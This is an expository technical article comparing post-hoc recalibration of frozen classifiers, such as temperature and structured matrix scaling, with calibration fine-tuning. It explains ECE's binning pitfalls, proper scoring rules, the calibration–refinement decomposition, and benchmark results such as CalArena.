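# Recalibrating a Frozen Classifier or Fine-Tuning the Whole Network: Effects on Calibration

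## Calibration and the two ways to correct it

Most modern classifiers output a probability for each class as well as choosing one. A classifier is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the classes actually occur. For example, if a calibrated diagnostic model gives each of a thousand scans an 80% chance of showing a tumour, about 800 of them do show one. Calibration matters when people act on the probability as well as the label. A hospital that sends uncertain cases to a doctor needs its model's 60% predictions to be wrong more often than its 99% predictions.

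Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared LeNet, an old five-layer design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet classified more images correctly, but its average confidence far exceeded its accuracy, while LeNet's nearly matched. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, note however that models pretrained in a single pass over a very large dataset are often well calibrated, though they tend to lose this calibration during fine-tuning for a particular task.

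There are two broad ways to correct a badly calibrated network. One is to freeze the network and fit a small correction to its outputs, using labelled data held out from training. The other is to continue training all its weights on the training data, with an objective meant to improve its calibration. Whether the small correction works as well on new data as fine-tuning does is harder to determine than it looks, partly because the two methods differ in more than one respect and partly because the most popular measure of calibration can easily be misleading.

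### Confidence, and two meanings of "calibrated"

For a problem with $K$ classes, the last layer of a network produces $K$ raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials make every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. The prediction is the class with the largest $p_k$, and the confidence is that $p_k$. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the margin $m$ between the larger logit and the smaller one. It equals $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so a margin of 0 gives 0.5 and a margin of 4 gives 0.982.

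Guo and colleagues define calibration for the predicted class only. Among all predictions with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ must be correct, for every value of $p$. Full calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to match the label frequencies. For example, among all inputs to which a three-class model assigns the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, 60% must belong to class one, 30% to class two and 10% to class three. If the real shares are 60%, 10% and 30%, the model is still calibrated for its predicted class on these inputs, but its probabilities for the other two classes are each off by 20 percentage points.

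Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, imagine a medical system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. The doctor surely cares whether the 10% is accurate, and good calibration on "benign" is no evidence that it is.

Most papers measure predicted-class calibration because full calibration is hard to check. Checking it requires estimating label frequencies throughout a space with as many dimensions as there are classes, and with 1,000 classes no ordinary test set is big enough. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, proved that predicted-class error is a lower bound on full calibration error, provided both use matching measures of distance. A model with a small predicted-class error can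 therefore still have a larger full calibration error.

### Expected calibration error and its bins

The usual summary number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The recipe is to sort $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, often 15 bins of equal width, and then compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

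Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, so bins with more predictions get more weight. An ECE of 0.05 means confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average.

Predictions are grouped into bins because confidence is a continuous number. Hardly any two test inputs get a confidence of exactly 0.9137, so accuracy at exactly that level can't be measured. Grouping predictions with similar confidence solves this, but it also lets errors cancel. Suppose half the predictions in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 have confidence 0.92 and are right 98% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.98 and are right 92% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to the measured calibration error. Splitting the bin at 0.95 would show a gap of 0.06 in each half.

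Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can only understate the true calibration error. They also found this in an image classifier that they had already recalibrated, tested on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. With 15 bins, its calibration error seemed to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

Using too many bins also distorts the estimate, because test sets are finite. When a bin holds few predictions, its accuracy varies by chance, and the absolute value in the formula turns every deviation into a positive gap. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences resembled those of a real image network. They drew 200 predictions at a time, sorted them into 15 bins, and repeated this a million times. The binned estimate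 was systematically too high, even though the model's true error was zero. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with sample size. The bias also affected practical choices. When they used the binned measure to choose between three recalibration methods for each of ten networks, the choice agreed with their best estimate of the truth for only three of them.

Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) prove in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* that computing a binned ECE is equivalent to fitting a sawtooth-shaped curve to the test set labels, with one tooth per bin. The number of bins sets the curve's flexibility, and the curve can underfit or overfit like any other fitted curve.

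The estimated ECE also depends on where the bin edges fall. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. An event happens for three quarters of all inputs, and a model always forecasts 0.75, so its ECE is zero. If the forecast changes to 0.749 wherever the event happens and 0.751 wherever it doesn't, the true ECE rises to 0.376, because forecasts of 0.749 always come true and forecasts of 0.751 never do. Ten equal-width bins put both values in the same bin and give an ECE close to zero, while twenty bins have an edge at 0.75 and give 0.376.

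Changing the number of bins has a milder effect in real cases. *Rescaling confidence* (2026), a study of how language models rate their own certainty, reports that GPT-5.2's ECE on a large multiple-choice test differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 and 20 bins, because the model's ratings clustered on a few values such as 95 and 100. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which deals with labelling every pixel of an image, found that the ranking of calibration methods stayed the same from 20 bins to 50. So a large difference in ECE will usually remain when the number of bins changes, while a difference of a few thousandths at a single bin count is weak evidence of a real difference in calibration.

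### Log loss and the Brier score

Two other measures need no bins. Write $p_{i,k}$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$ on input $i$, and $y_i$ for the true class. The log loss, which is also the standard training objective under the name cross-entropy, is

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{i,y_i}$$

and the Brier score is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_{i,k} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\bigr)^2$$

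where $\mathbf{1}[y_i = k]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. (In two-class problems some authors count one class only, which halves the number.) Lower is better for both.

Log loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, so their expected value is lowest when the classifier outputs the true probabilities. If an outcome has a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 has the best expected score. The two differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. Log loss becomes infinite if the classifier gives probability zero to the true class of even one input, while a single prediction can add at most 2 to the sum in the Brier score.

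### What changes, and on which data

Recalibration freezes a trained classifier $f$ and uses a held-out split, labelled examples not used in training, to fit a function $g$ that maps the classifier's probabilities to better-calibrated ones. The prediction for a new input $x$ is then $g(f(x))$. The best-known choice of $g$ is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one positive number $T$, chosen to minimize log loss on the held-out split. This keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. As Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalArena*, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 recalibration experiments, the method needs only the classifier's outputs and therefore works on models whose weights are secret. It also assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the held-out split and the data met in use come from the same distribution.

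Calibration fine-tuning can change every weight in the network, including those of the backbone, the layers that turn an input into features before the last layers classify it. *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) surveys the objectives used for this training. Some add a penalty for miscalibration to the ordinary loss. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the true class to slightly below 1, which discourages extreme confidence. Focal loss reduces the contribution of examples that the network already classifies correctly with ease. The whole labelled set stays available for training, but there are extra settings to tune.

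Each method combines a choice of which parameters to change with a separate choice of which data to fit them on. There are four possible combinations.

| | Held-out data | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Small correction, network frozen** | Recalibration, such as temperature scaling | A temperature fitted on examples that the network has already learned |
| **All weights** | Further training of the whole network on the held-out split | Calibration fine-tuning |

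When people ask whether a frozen classifier with a small correction generalises as well as a fine-tuned one, they are comparing the top left of the grid with the bottom right, which differ in both the number of parameters fitted and the data used to fit them. If the temperature-scaled network is better calibrated on new inputs, the reason might be the number of parameters, since one number can hardly overfit a few thousand examples and millions of weights easily can. Or it might be the data, since a network is usually right more often on examples it trained on, which makes high confidence look justified. An experiment that covers only these two corners can't separate the explanations. Someone would also have to fit a temperature on the training set, or fine-tune on the held-out split, to see which change worsens calibration.

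Few methods fall squarely in the off-diagonal cells, but one from Kalampalikis and colleagues comes close to the top right. They attach a small calibrator to a network (a single temperature, a matrix, or the network's own final layer) and train it on the same batches of training data as the rest of the network, but with a lower learning rate so that it adapts more slowly. On three image datasets, the jointly trained calibrators generally matched or beat the same calibrators fitted afterwards on validation data. This result calls into question whether held-out data are indispensable, but it isn't a clean test of the data factor, because the rest of the network learns alongside the calibrator and so both factors change again.

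The two rows of the grid are the ends of a scale that runs from training few parameters to training all of them. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) describes an intermediate method that trains a backbone, freezes it, and then trains a new linear last layer with a calibration objective. That layer has many more parameters than temperature scaling and far fewer than the whole network.

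### Calibration error and refinement error

A proper scoring rule such as log loss mixes together two kinds of fault, and the two correction strategies have different powers over them. Consider all inputs that receive the same output from the classifier $f$, and let $C$ be the actual label frequencies among them. Berta and colleagues write the expected loss as

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(f(X),C)]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e(C)]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

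The calibration error is the distance $d$ between what the classifier outputs and the frequencies $C$ it should have output. For log loss, $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_k C_k \ln (C_k/f_k)$, and for the Brier score it is the squared distance. ECE is a similar measure that uses absolute gaps, usually for the predicted class alone. The refinement error is the uncertainty $e$ that remains in the labels once the output is known. For log loss, this is the entropy $-\sum_k C_k \ln C_k$. It is zero if the output determines the label, and large if inputs of different classes get the same output.

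A small example makes the split concrete. A two-class model gives every prediction a logit margin of 4, so its confidence is always 0.982. On new inputs it is right 90% of the time, whichever class it predicts. Its log loss is

$$-0.9\ln 0.982 - 0.1\ln 0.018 = 0.418$$

The best possible recalibration replaces 0.982 by 0.9, which here takes a temperature of about 1.82. The log loss falls to

$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.325$$

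The difference, 0.093, was calibration error. The remaining 0.325 is refinement error, which no further adjustment of the outputs can reduce. The model has only two outputs, one for each class, and each is right 90% of the time.

For any classifier $f$, no correction $g$ applied to its outputs can lower the refinement error. Berta and colleagues prove that the refinement error of $f$ equals the lowest expected loss that any function of $f$'s outputs can reach. By the same theorem, the refinement error of the corrected classifier is the lowest expected loss that any function $h$ of $g(f(x))$ can reach. But $h(g(f(x)))$ is also a function of $f(x)$, so this minimum is taken over a subset of the functions considered for $f$ and can't be lower.

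The two are equal if $g$ never maps two different outputs to the same value, because then $h$ can undo $g$. Temperature scaling has this property. Methods that merge outputs, such as replacing every confidence in a bin with one value, may increase refinement error.

Retraining the weights is free of this limit. Suppose that the inputs in the example really come in two kinds, one that a better network would always classify correctly and one that it would get right 80% of the time, in equal numbers. Accuracy is still 90%. If the retrained network separates the two kinds and gives them confidences of 1.0 and 0.8, its log loss is

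$$\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12\,(-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2) = 0.250$$

The frozen model gives both kinds of input the same margin of 4, so a recalibration function applied to that margin must return the same output for both. Recalibration therefore cannot improve on 0.325, however much held-out data there is.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits refinement error further into two parts. One comes from giving the same output to inputs with different true probabilities, and no model using the same inputs could remove the other. If the inputs reveal nothing about the label beyond which of the two kinds of input they are, retraining could remove 0.075 of the example's 0.325, and the other 0.250 would remain.

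Changing the weights can also make the network worse, however. Suppose fine-tuning for calibration lowers its accuracy by five points, to 85%, and leaves it with a confidence of 0.85 on every prediction. The network is now perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is 0.423, slightly worse than that of the overconfident model it replaced.

*On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (2021) reports that many popular training methods, including label smoothing, improve calibration by lowering confidence on all predictions, which makes correct and incorrect predictions harder to tell apart. Berta and colleagues tracked a network during ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image set, and found that calibration error and refinement error reached their minima at different times. The epoch with the lowest validation loss was a compromise between the two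 and minimized neither.

### Why a low ECE proves little

A classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the class frequencies is perfectly calibrated but useless. On a dataset of half dogs and half cats, it gives each class a probability of 0.5 for every picture. Half of its predictions are right and its confidence is 0.5, so its ECE is zero. The overconfident model in the example above is right nine times out of ten but has an ECE of 0.082. The useless model therefore has the better ECE, but its log loss is worse, at $\ln 2 = 0.693$ against 0.418.

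Papers also report accuracy alongside ECE, which exposes the constant predictor but not a method that Chidambaram and Ge call mean replacement recalibration. This method keeps the original network's predicted classes but replaces every confidence with the network's accuracy on a held-out split. Accuracy doesn't change because the predicted classes stay the same. ECE falls almost to zero because a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy is calibrated for the predicted class by construction.

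They tried it on a widely used vision transformer, a type of image network, fitting on 10,000 ImageNet images and testing on 40,000. The results for four versions of the network, with 15 bins, were as follows (lower is better except for accuracy).

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 85.14% | 0.094 | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 0.026 | 0.568 | 0.220 |
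| Histogram binning | 82.03% | 0.051 | infinite | 0.272 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14% | 0.002 | 1.447 | 0.275 |

Mean replacement's ECE is less than a tenth of temperature scaling's, and it would look like the state of the art if judged only on accuracy and ECE. Its flaw shows in the log loss and the Brier score. Because mean replacement gives no probabilities for the other 999 classes, Chidambaram and Ge spread the leftover probability evenly over them to compute these scores, and the log loss more than doubled. Histogram binning, an established method that replaces the probabilities in each bin with an observed frequency, has a milder form of the same problem. It cut the ECE nearly in half but made the Brier score worse.

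Nobody would deploy mean replacement, but a more respectable method might get part of its good ECE in the same way, and the field's reporting habits could let this go unnoticed. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report only accuracy and ECE or its variants as their main results, including an early study of mixup (training on blends of pairs of examples) and early work on language models that answer questions. They don't dispute those papers' findings, many of which others have since confirmed. They ask that new work report a proper scoring rule alongside the calibration error.

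The scoring rule also has to cover all the classes. Some papers compute a Brier score from the confidence alone, treating each prediction as right or wrong. With 1,000 classes, a classifier that is wrong on every input, with confidence just above 0.001, gets a nearly perfect Brier score this way and an ECE of about 0.001.

When recalibration methods are compared on the same frozen network, any fall in log loss or Brier score must come from better calibration, because a correction can't lower refinement error. Berta and colleagues therefore rank the methods in *CalArena* by the drop in Brier score and keep ECE as a diagnostic. A fine-tuned network's loss, however, may have fallen because its confidence improved, because it separates the classes better, or both, so comparing it with a frozen network requires estimates of both calibration and refinement error. In their work on early stopping,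 Berta and colleagues suggest getting these by fitting a temperature to each network on held-out data. The loss that remains is an estimate of refinement error, and the loss that the temperature removed is counted as calibration error.

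## Fitting a small correction to a frozen classifier

Recalibration takes five steps:

1. Train the network on the training split in the usual way.
2. Freeze it. No weight changes after this point.
3. Run the network once on every held-out example and store the logits next to the true label.
4. Choose a family of functions $g_\theta$ that turn logits into probabilities, and find the settings $\theta$ with the lowest average log loss on the stored examples.
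5. For each new input, compute the logits and apply the fitted function to them.

Step 4 solves

$$\min_\theta\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln g_\theta(z_i)_{y_i}$$

where $z_i$ holds the logits of held-out example $i$ and $y_i$ is its true class. The problem is tiny next to training. With 5,000 held-out examples and 100 classes, the stored logits form a table of half a million numbers, and the fit never needs the network again.

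Some classifiers output only probabilities. The logarithms of these probabilities can replace the logits, because applying the softmax to $\ln p$ returns $p$. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues found that fitting on log-probabilities was never significantly worse than fitting on raw logits, on image benchmarks where both were available.

### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

With two classes, let $m$ be the logit of class 1 minus the logit of class 0, and let $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. The uncorrected probability of class 1 is $\sigma(m)$. John Platt proposed a two-parameter correction in 1999 for support vector machines, an older type of classifier whose scores aren't probabilities at all:

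$$\text{Platt scaling:}\quad \sigma(a m + b)$$

The slope $a$ stretches or shrinks the margin, and the intercept $b$ moves every prediction towards one class. Temperature scaling drops the intercept and writes the slope as $1/T$. It also works for any number of classes:

$$\text{Temperature scaling:}\quad \text{softmax}(z/T)$$

A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises every confidence.

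The overconfident two-class model from earlier has a margin of 4 on every prediction and is right 90% of the time. Dividing by $T$ gives a new margin $u = 4/T$ and a log loss of

$$L(u) = -0.9\ln\sigma(u) - 0.1\ln(1-\sigma(u))$$

The derivative simplifies to $L'(u) = \sigma(u) - 0.9$. It is zero when the confidence is 0.9, so $u = \ln(0.9/0.1) = \ln 9 \approx 2.197$. The best temperature is therefore $T = 4/\ln 9 \approx 1.82$, as stated earlier.

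Real networks produce many different margins, and one temperature has to serve them all. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_k p_{i,k}(T)\, z_{i,k}$$

where $p_{i,k}(T)$ is the scaled probability of class $k$. The left side is the average logit of the true class, and the right side is the average that the scaled probabilities imply. In the example the left side is $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$, and the right side is 3.6 only when the confidence is 0.9.

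Software can fit $T$ poorly. The log loss is convex in $1/T$, so any local minimum is the global one, but it isn't convex in $T$. Berta and colleagues surveyed public implementations for their early-stopping paper and found that most search over $T$ itself, and that the step size of the search sometimes gave a worse result than necessary. Their own version uses bisection to find where the derivative with respect to $1/T$ is zero. If the network is right on every held-out example, the loss keeps falling as $T$ goes to zero and every confidence goes to 1. To prevent this, they mix the uniform distribution into the output with weight $1/(n+1)$.

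A single temperature $T$ can't fix every kind of miscalibration. Suppose a two-class model is right 50% of the time when its confidence is 0.6 and 99% of the time when its confidence is 0.9. The 0.6 predictions need a temperature above 1, and the 0.9 predictions need one below 1. Any single $T$ other than 1 therefore worsens the calibration of one group.

### Vector and matrix scaling

Guo and colleagues proposed two larger families for $K$ classes. Vector scaling gives each class its own slope and intercept, and matrix scaling lets the corrected logit of each class depend on the logits of all the others:

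$$\text{Vector scaling:}\quad \text{softmax}(a_1 z_1 + b_1, \dots, a_K z_K + b_K)$$

$$\text{Matrix scaling:}\quad \text{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

Vector scaling has $2K$ parameters. Matrix scaling has $K(K+1)$, which is 110 for ten classes and 10,100 for a hundred.

A simple case shows when the extra parameters matter. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the margin $m$ follows a bell curve in each, with means $\mu_1, \mu_0$ and standard deviations $s_1, s_0$. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of class 1 given $m$ are

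$$\ln\frac{s_0}{s_1} + \frac{(m-\mu_0)^2}{2s_0^2} - \frac{(m-\mu_1)^2}{2s_1^2}$$

If the two standard deviations are equal, the $m^2$ terms cancel and the correct map is linear in $m$, so Platt scaling is exactly right. If the means are also opposite ($\mu_0 = -\mu_1$), the intercept disappears and temperature scaling is exactly right. If the standard deviations differ, the correct map contains $m^2$, and neither method can represent it.

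*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller et al., 2025) extends this argument to $K$ classes. Matrix scaling is exactly right if every class's bell curve has the same spread and orientation. Otherwise the correct map is quadratic and has $K^3 + K^2 + K$ parameters, which is over a million for 100 classes. Real logits don't follow bell curves exactly, so this is a reason to try richer maps but doesn't guarantee that they work.

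### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

The methods so far assume a formula. Histogram binning and isotonic regression read the correction from the held-out data more directly.

Histogram binning sorts the held-out predictions into bins by their probability for a class and records how often the class occurs in each bin. The frequency in a bin then replaces the probability of any new prediction that falls in it. The bins can have equal width or hold equal numbers of examples.

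Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function of the predicted probability, choosing the steps that minimize squared error against the 0/1 labels. Suppose five held-out examples have predicted probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 for class 1, and their labels are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The labels decrease from 1 to 0 between 0.4 and 0.6, so the algorithm pools those two examples and replaces both labels with their average. The fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

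This fit is risky at its ends. For example, a new input with a score of 0.95 gets a probability of exactly 1, so the log loss is infinite if the input belongs to class 0. A variant called centred isotonic regression reduces the flat stretches by placing each pooled average at the middle of its block and connecting these points with straight lines.

Both methods handle one probability at a time. With many classes, the usual approach is to fit a separate function for each class against all the rest, then rescale the results to sum to one.

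### Which maps keep the predicted class

| Map | Fitted numbers for $K$ classes | Predicted class unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Always |
| Platt scaling (two classes) | 2 | Only if the intercept moves no prediction across 0.5 |
| Vector scaling | $2K$ | Not guaranteed |
| Matrix scaling | $K(K+1)$ | Not guaranteed |
| Histogram binning | One per bin and class | Not guaranteed |
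| Isotonic regression | Depends on the data | Not guaranteed |

An intercept can change which logit is largest. With $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, Platt scaling turns a margin of 0.5 into $-0.5$, and the prediction switches from class 1 to class 0. In a two-class problem, isotonic regression never reverses the order of two inputs, but it can change the predicted class by mapping a probability of 0.6 to 0.4. One-against-the-rest fits can also reorder the classes, since each class gets its own correction.

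Changing the predicted class can sometimes help, as when a model predicts class 1 too often and moving the decision boundary makes it more accurate. Temperature scaling leaves the predicted class unchanged, which is one reason for its popularity.

Even temperature scaling can change the order of inputs by confidence when there are more than two classes. For example, an input with logits 1, 0 and −10 and another with logits 1.7, 0 and 0 both have a confidence of about 0.73. At $T = 2$, the first falls to 0.62 and the second to 0.54, because two other classes gain substantial probability in the second input and only one does in the first. A system that sends its least confident cases to a human might therefore send different cases after scaling.

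### Flexibility against sampling error

A map with more parameters can fit more complicated patterns of miscalibration, but it needs more held-out data to estimate them. The standard error of an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ examples is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. With 1,000 examples and 90% accuracy, this is about one percentage point.

In the running example, the fitted temperature depends only on the held-out accuracy. If the accuracy is measured one standard error too high or too low, the fitted $T$ is 1.73 or 1.91 instead of 1.82. Either error adds about 0.0005 to the log loss on new data, far less than the 0.093 that the correction removes.

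Splitting the same 1,000 examples into ten bins of 100 gives each bin a standard error of three points at 90% accuracy and five points at 50%. The average increase in log loss from this error is about ten times larger, at 0.005. Binning may still be worthwhile if a single temperature can't correct the pattern of miscalibration.

By a standard approximation, estimating $d$ parameters from $n$ examples adds about $d/2n$ to the log loss on new data if the family contains the right map. For matrix scaling with ten classes and 5,000 examples, this is about 0.01. With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, more than the number of examples, so the approximation breaks down and an unrestricted fit can largely memorise the held-out labels.

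Structured matrix scaling tries to get the flexibility without this cost. Berta and colleagues first apply temperature scaling, and then fit

$$\text{softmax}\bigl((I + \text{diag}(v) + M)\,z + b\bigr)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $v$ adjusts the slope of each class, $M$ holds the links between different classes and $b$ holds the intercepts. They add a penalty to the log loss for each of the three groups:

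$$\lambda_b\frac{K^\rho}{n^\tau}\lVert b\rVert + \lambda_v\frac{K^\rho}{n^\tau}\lVert v\rVert + \lambda_M\frac{(K(K-1))^\rho}{n^\tau}\lVert M\rVert$$

The penalties grow with the number of parameters in a group and shrink as the held-out split gets larger. With few examples, $v$, $M$ and $b$ stay near zero and the method is almost the same as temperature scaling, but it approaches full matrix scaling as the number of examples grows. The constants $\lambda$, $\rho$ and $\tau$ have default values, so users don't have to tune them for each dataset.

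### CalArena

These methods were hard to compare for a long time because papers tested them on a few datasets with different software. Berta and colleagues built *CalArena* (2026) to address this. Each experiment in the benchmark consists of one trained model's stored predictions on the validation and test sets of one dataset. Each recalibration method is fitted to the validation predictions and evaluated on the test predictions. Most experiments use tabular data (rows with columns such as age or income), and the rest use images.

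The main score is a method's winrate, which is the share of competitors it beats on Brier score improvement in each experiment, averaged over experiments. The uncorrected model is one of the competitors. The approximate winrates were as follows:

| Task | Experiments | Uncorrected model | Best methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, classical tabular models | 832 | 0.5 | 0.6 (spline, quadratic, beta) |
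| Two classes, recent tabular models | 314 | Below 0.5 | Above 0.7 (spline, quadratic, beta) |
| Two classes, images | 13 | Below 0.2 | Above 0.8 (Platt scaling on logits) |
| Several classes, classical tabular models | 520 | Below 0.5 | Nearly 0.7 (structured matrix scaling) |
| Several classes, images | 20 | Below 0.2 | Nearly 0.95 (structured matrix scaling) |

Spline calibration fits a smooth curve and penalizes its curvature. Quadratic scaling adds an $m^2$ term to Platt scaling. Beta calibration uses $\sigma(a\ln p - b\ln(1-p) + c)$, which becomes Platt scaling on logits when $a = b$.

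The benefit of recalibration depends heavily on the model. For image networks with several classes, the uncorrected model won fewer than 20% of its comparisons, while structured matrix scaling won about 95%. For classical tabular models with two classes, such as logistic regression and boosted decision trees, the gain was small, and no method consistently beat the uncorrected model. Histogram binning made these models worse, as did Platt scaling when applied to probabilities instead of logits, which is how scikit-learn applies it.

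The benchmark also tests the trade-off between flexibility and sampling error. Plain matrix scaling was barely better than temperature scaling, despite its many extra parameters. Structured matrix scaling, which adds the penalties to the same parameters, ranked first on average over the multiclass tasks, so the penalties mattered more than the parameter count.

The ranking also changes with the number of classes. On classical tabular problems with three classes, structured matrix scaling won less than half of its comparisons against a spline fitted separately for each class, but its share of wins rose quickly once problems with four, five and six classes were included. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, matrix scaling would need about a million parameters, and Berta and colleagues left out both it and its structured version as too slow. Ensemble temperature scaling did best there. It takes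 a weighted average of the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled probabilities and the uniform distribution, and because none of the three reorders the classes, their average doesn't either. Of the methods that fit each class separately, only Platt scaling on logits improved on the uncorrected model.

Winrates count how often a method wins but not by how much, so a method that is slightly better every time scores 1.0. The image results rest on few experiments. The team that built the benchmark also invented structured matrix scaling and quadratic scaling, but it has published all the predictions and code, so anyone can check the rankings or add a competing method.

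### A second study of tabular data

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested 21 classifiers on two-class tabular problems using five-fold cross-validation. In each fold, they set aside part of the training data as a calibration split for five methods.

Three of these were isotonic regression, Platt scaling and beta calibration. The fourth, Venn–Abers prediction, fits isotonic regression twice for each new input, once with the input labeled 0 and once with it labeled 1, and combines the two results into one probability. The fifth, Pearsonify, adapts a technique for building prediction intervals.

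| Method | Average change in log loss | Share of cases where log loss improved |
|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% |

Isotonic regression slightly increased the average log loss, and Pearsonify increased it markedly. But isotonic regression cut the average Brier score by 3.7%, close to the 4.1% cut from Venn–Abers. This difference fits the danger of probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which can make log loss infinite but not the Brier score. Accuracy hardly changed for any method, and the largest average gain was 0.008%.

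The averages don't show the large differences between models. Calibration generally improved the log loss of linear discriminant analysis, a simple classical method, but worsened that of CatBoost, a strong boosted-tree model. CatBoost and TabICL, a neural network pretrained on many tables, both ranked ahead of their own calibrated versions on log loss.

Part of this may be unrelated to the calibration methods. Manokhin and Grønhaug point out that the calibrated version of each model trained on less data, because some was held out for calibration. A worse result could come from the smaller training set, the correction, or both. In *CalArena* the corrected and uncorrected versions use the same trained model, so its winrates measure the correction alone. The gains for classical two-class models were small there too, so the smaller training set can't fully explain the result.

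### Which network to freeze

Training produces a different network after every epoch (one pass through the training data), and the practitioner must choose which one to freeze. The usual choice, the network with the lowest validation loss, is a compromise between calibration error and refinement error. But a temperature fitted afterwards can remove much of the calibration error, so the better network to freeze may be one that separates the classes well but is poorly calibrated.

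Suppose the model in the running example is right 88% of the time with a margin of 2.5 at an early epoch, and 90% of the time with a margin of 4 at a later epoch.

| | Early epoch | Later epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 90% |
| Confidence | 0.924 | 0.982 |
| Log loss | 0.379 | 0.418 |
| Log loss after temperature scaling | 0.367 | 0.325 |

The raw loss favours the early epoch, but the later one is clearly better after scaling.

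Berta and colleagues recommend fitting a temperature on the validation set after every epoch and keeping the epoch with the lowest loss after scaling. They describe a typical case in deep learning where the validation loss before scaling rises while the network is still getting better at telling the classes apart. Once the network separates the training classes well, it can keep lowering the training loss by becoming more confident, which makes it overconfident on new data.

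They tested the rule with two image networks, using 10% of the training data for validation, and averaged ten runs. The table gives the test log loss, which was always measured after temperature scaling.

| Dataset and network | Epoch chosen by raw loss | Epoch chosen by loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
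| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| SVHN (house numbers), ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| SVHN (house numbers), WideResNet | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The gain was about 3% on CIFAR-100 and not measurable on SVHN. Accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1% for the ResNet on CIFAR-10 but hardly changed on CIFAR-100, so the gain on CIFAR-100 came mostly from better probabilities.

On tabular data, using the same validation set to choose the epoch and fit the temperature worked at least as well as a more careful version with cross-validation, perhaps because fitting only one parameter carries little risk of overfitting. The size of the validation set mattered. The advantage was clear only on datasets with about 10,000 examples or more, of which 1,600 were for validation, and results on smaller datasets were noisy.

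### When classes overlap

The strongest theoretical case against temperature scaling comes from Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*. Classes overlap when the same kind of input can belong to more than one of them, as when two species of bird look alike in some photographs. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- There are many classes of roughly equal size, many of them overlap with a few others, and the training set is very large compared with the number of classes.
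- The network fits every training label. The logit of the labelled class exceeds every other logit by more than $\ln K$, and the other logits differ from each other by at most a constant.
- The logit of the labelled class barely changes close to many of the training points in the overlap.

Then even the best temperature, chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities, leaves a calibration error that grows in proportion to $\ln K$. They measure this error as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the network's. The error from uniform guessing grows at the same rate, so they conclude that the scaled network is asymptotically no better than random.

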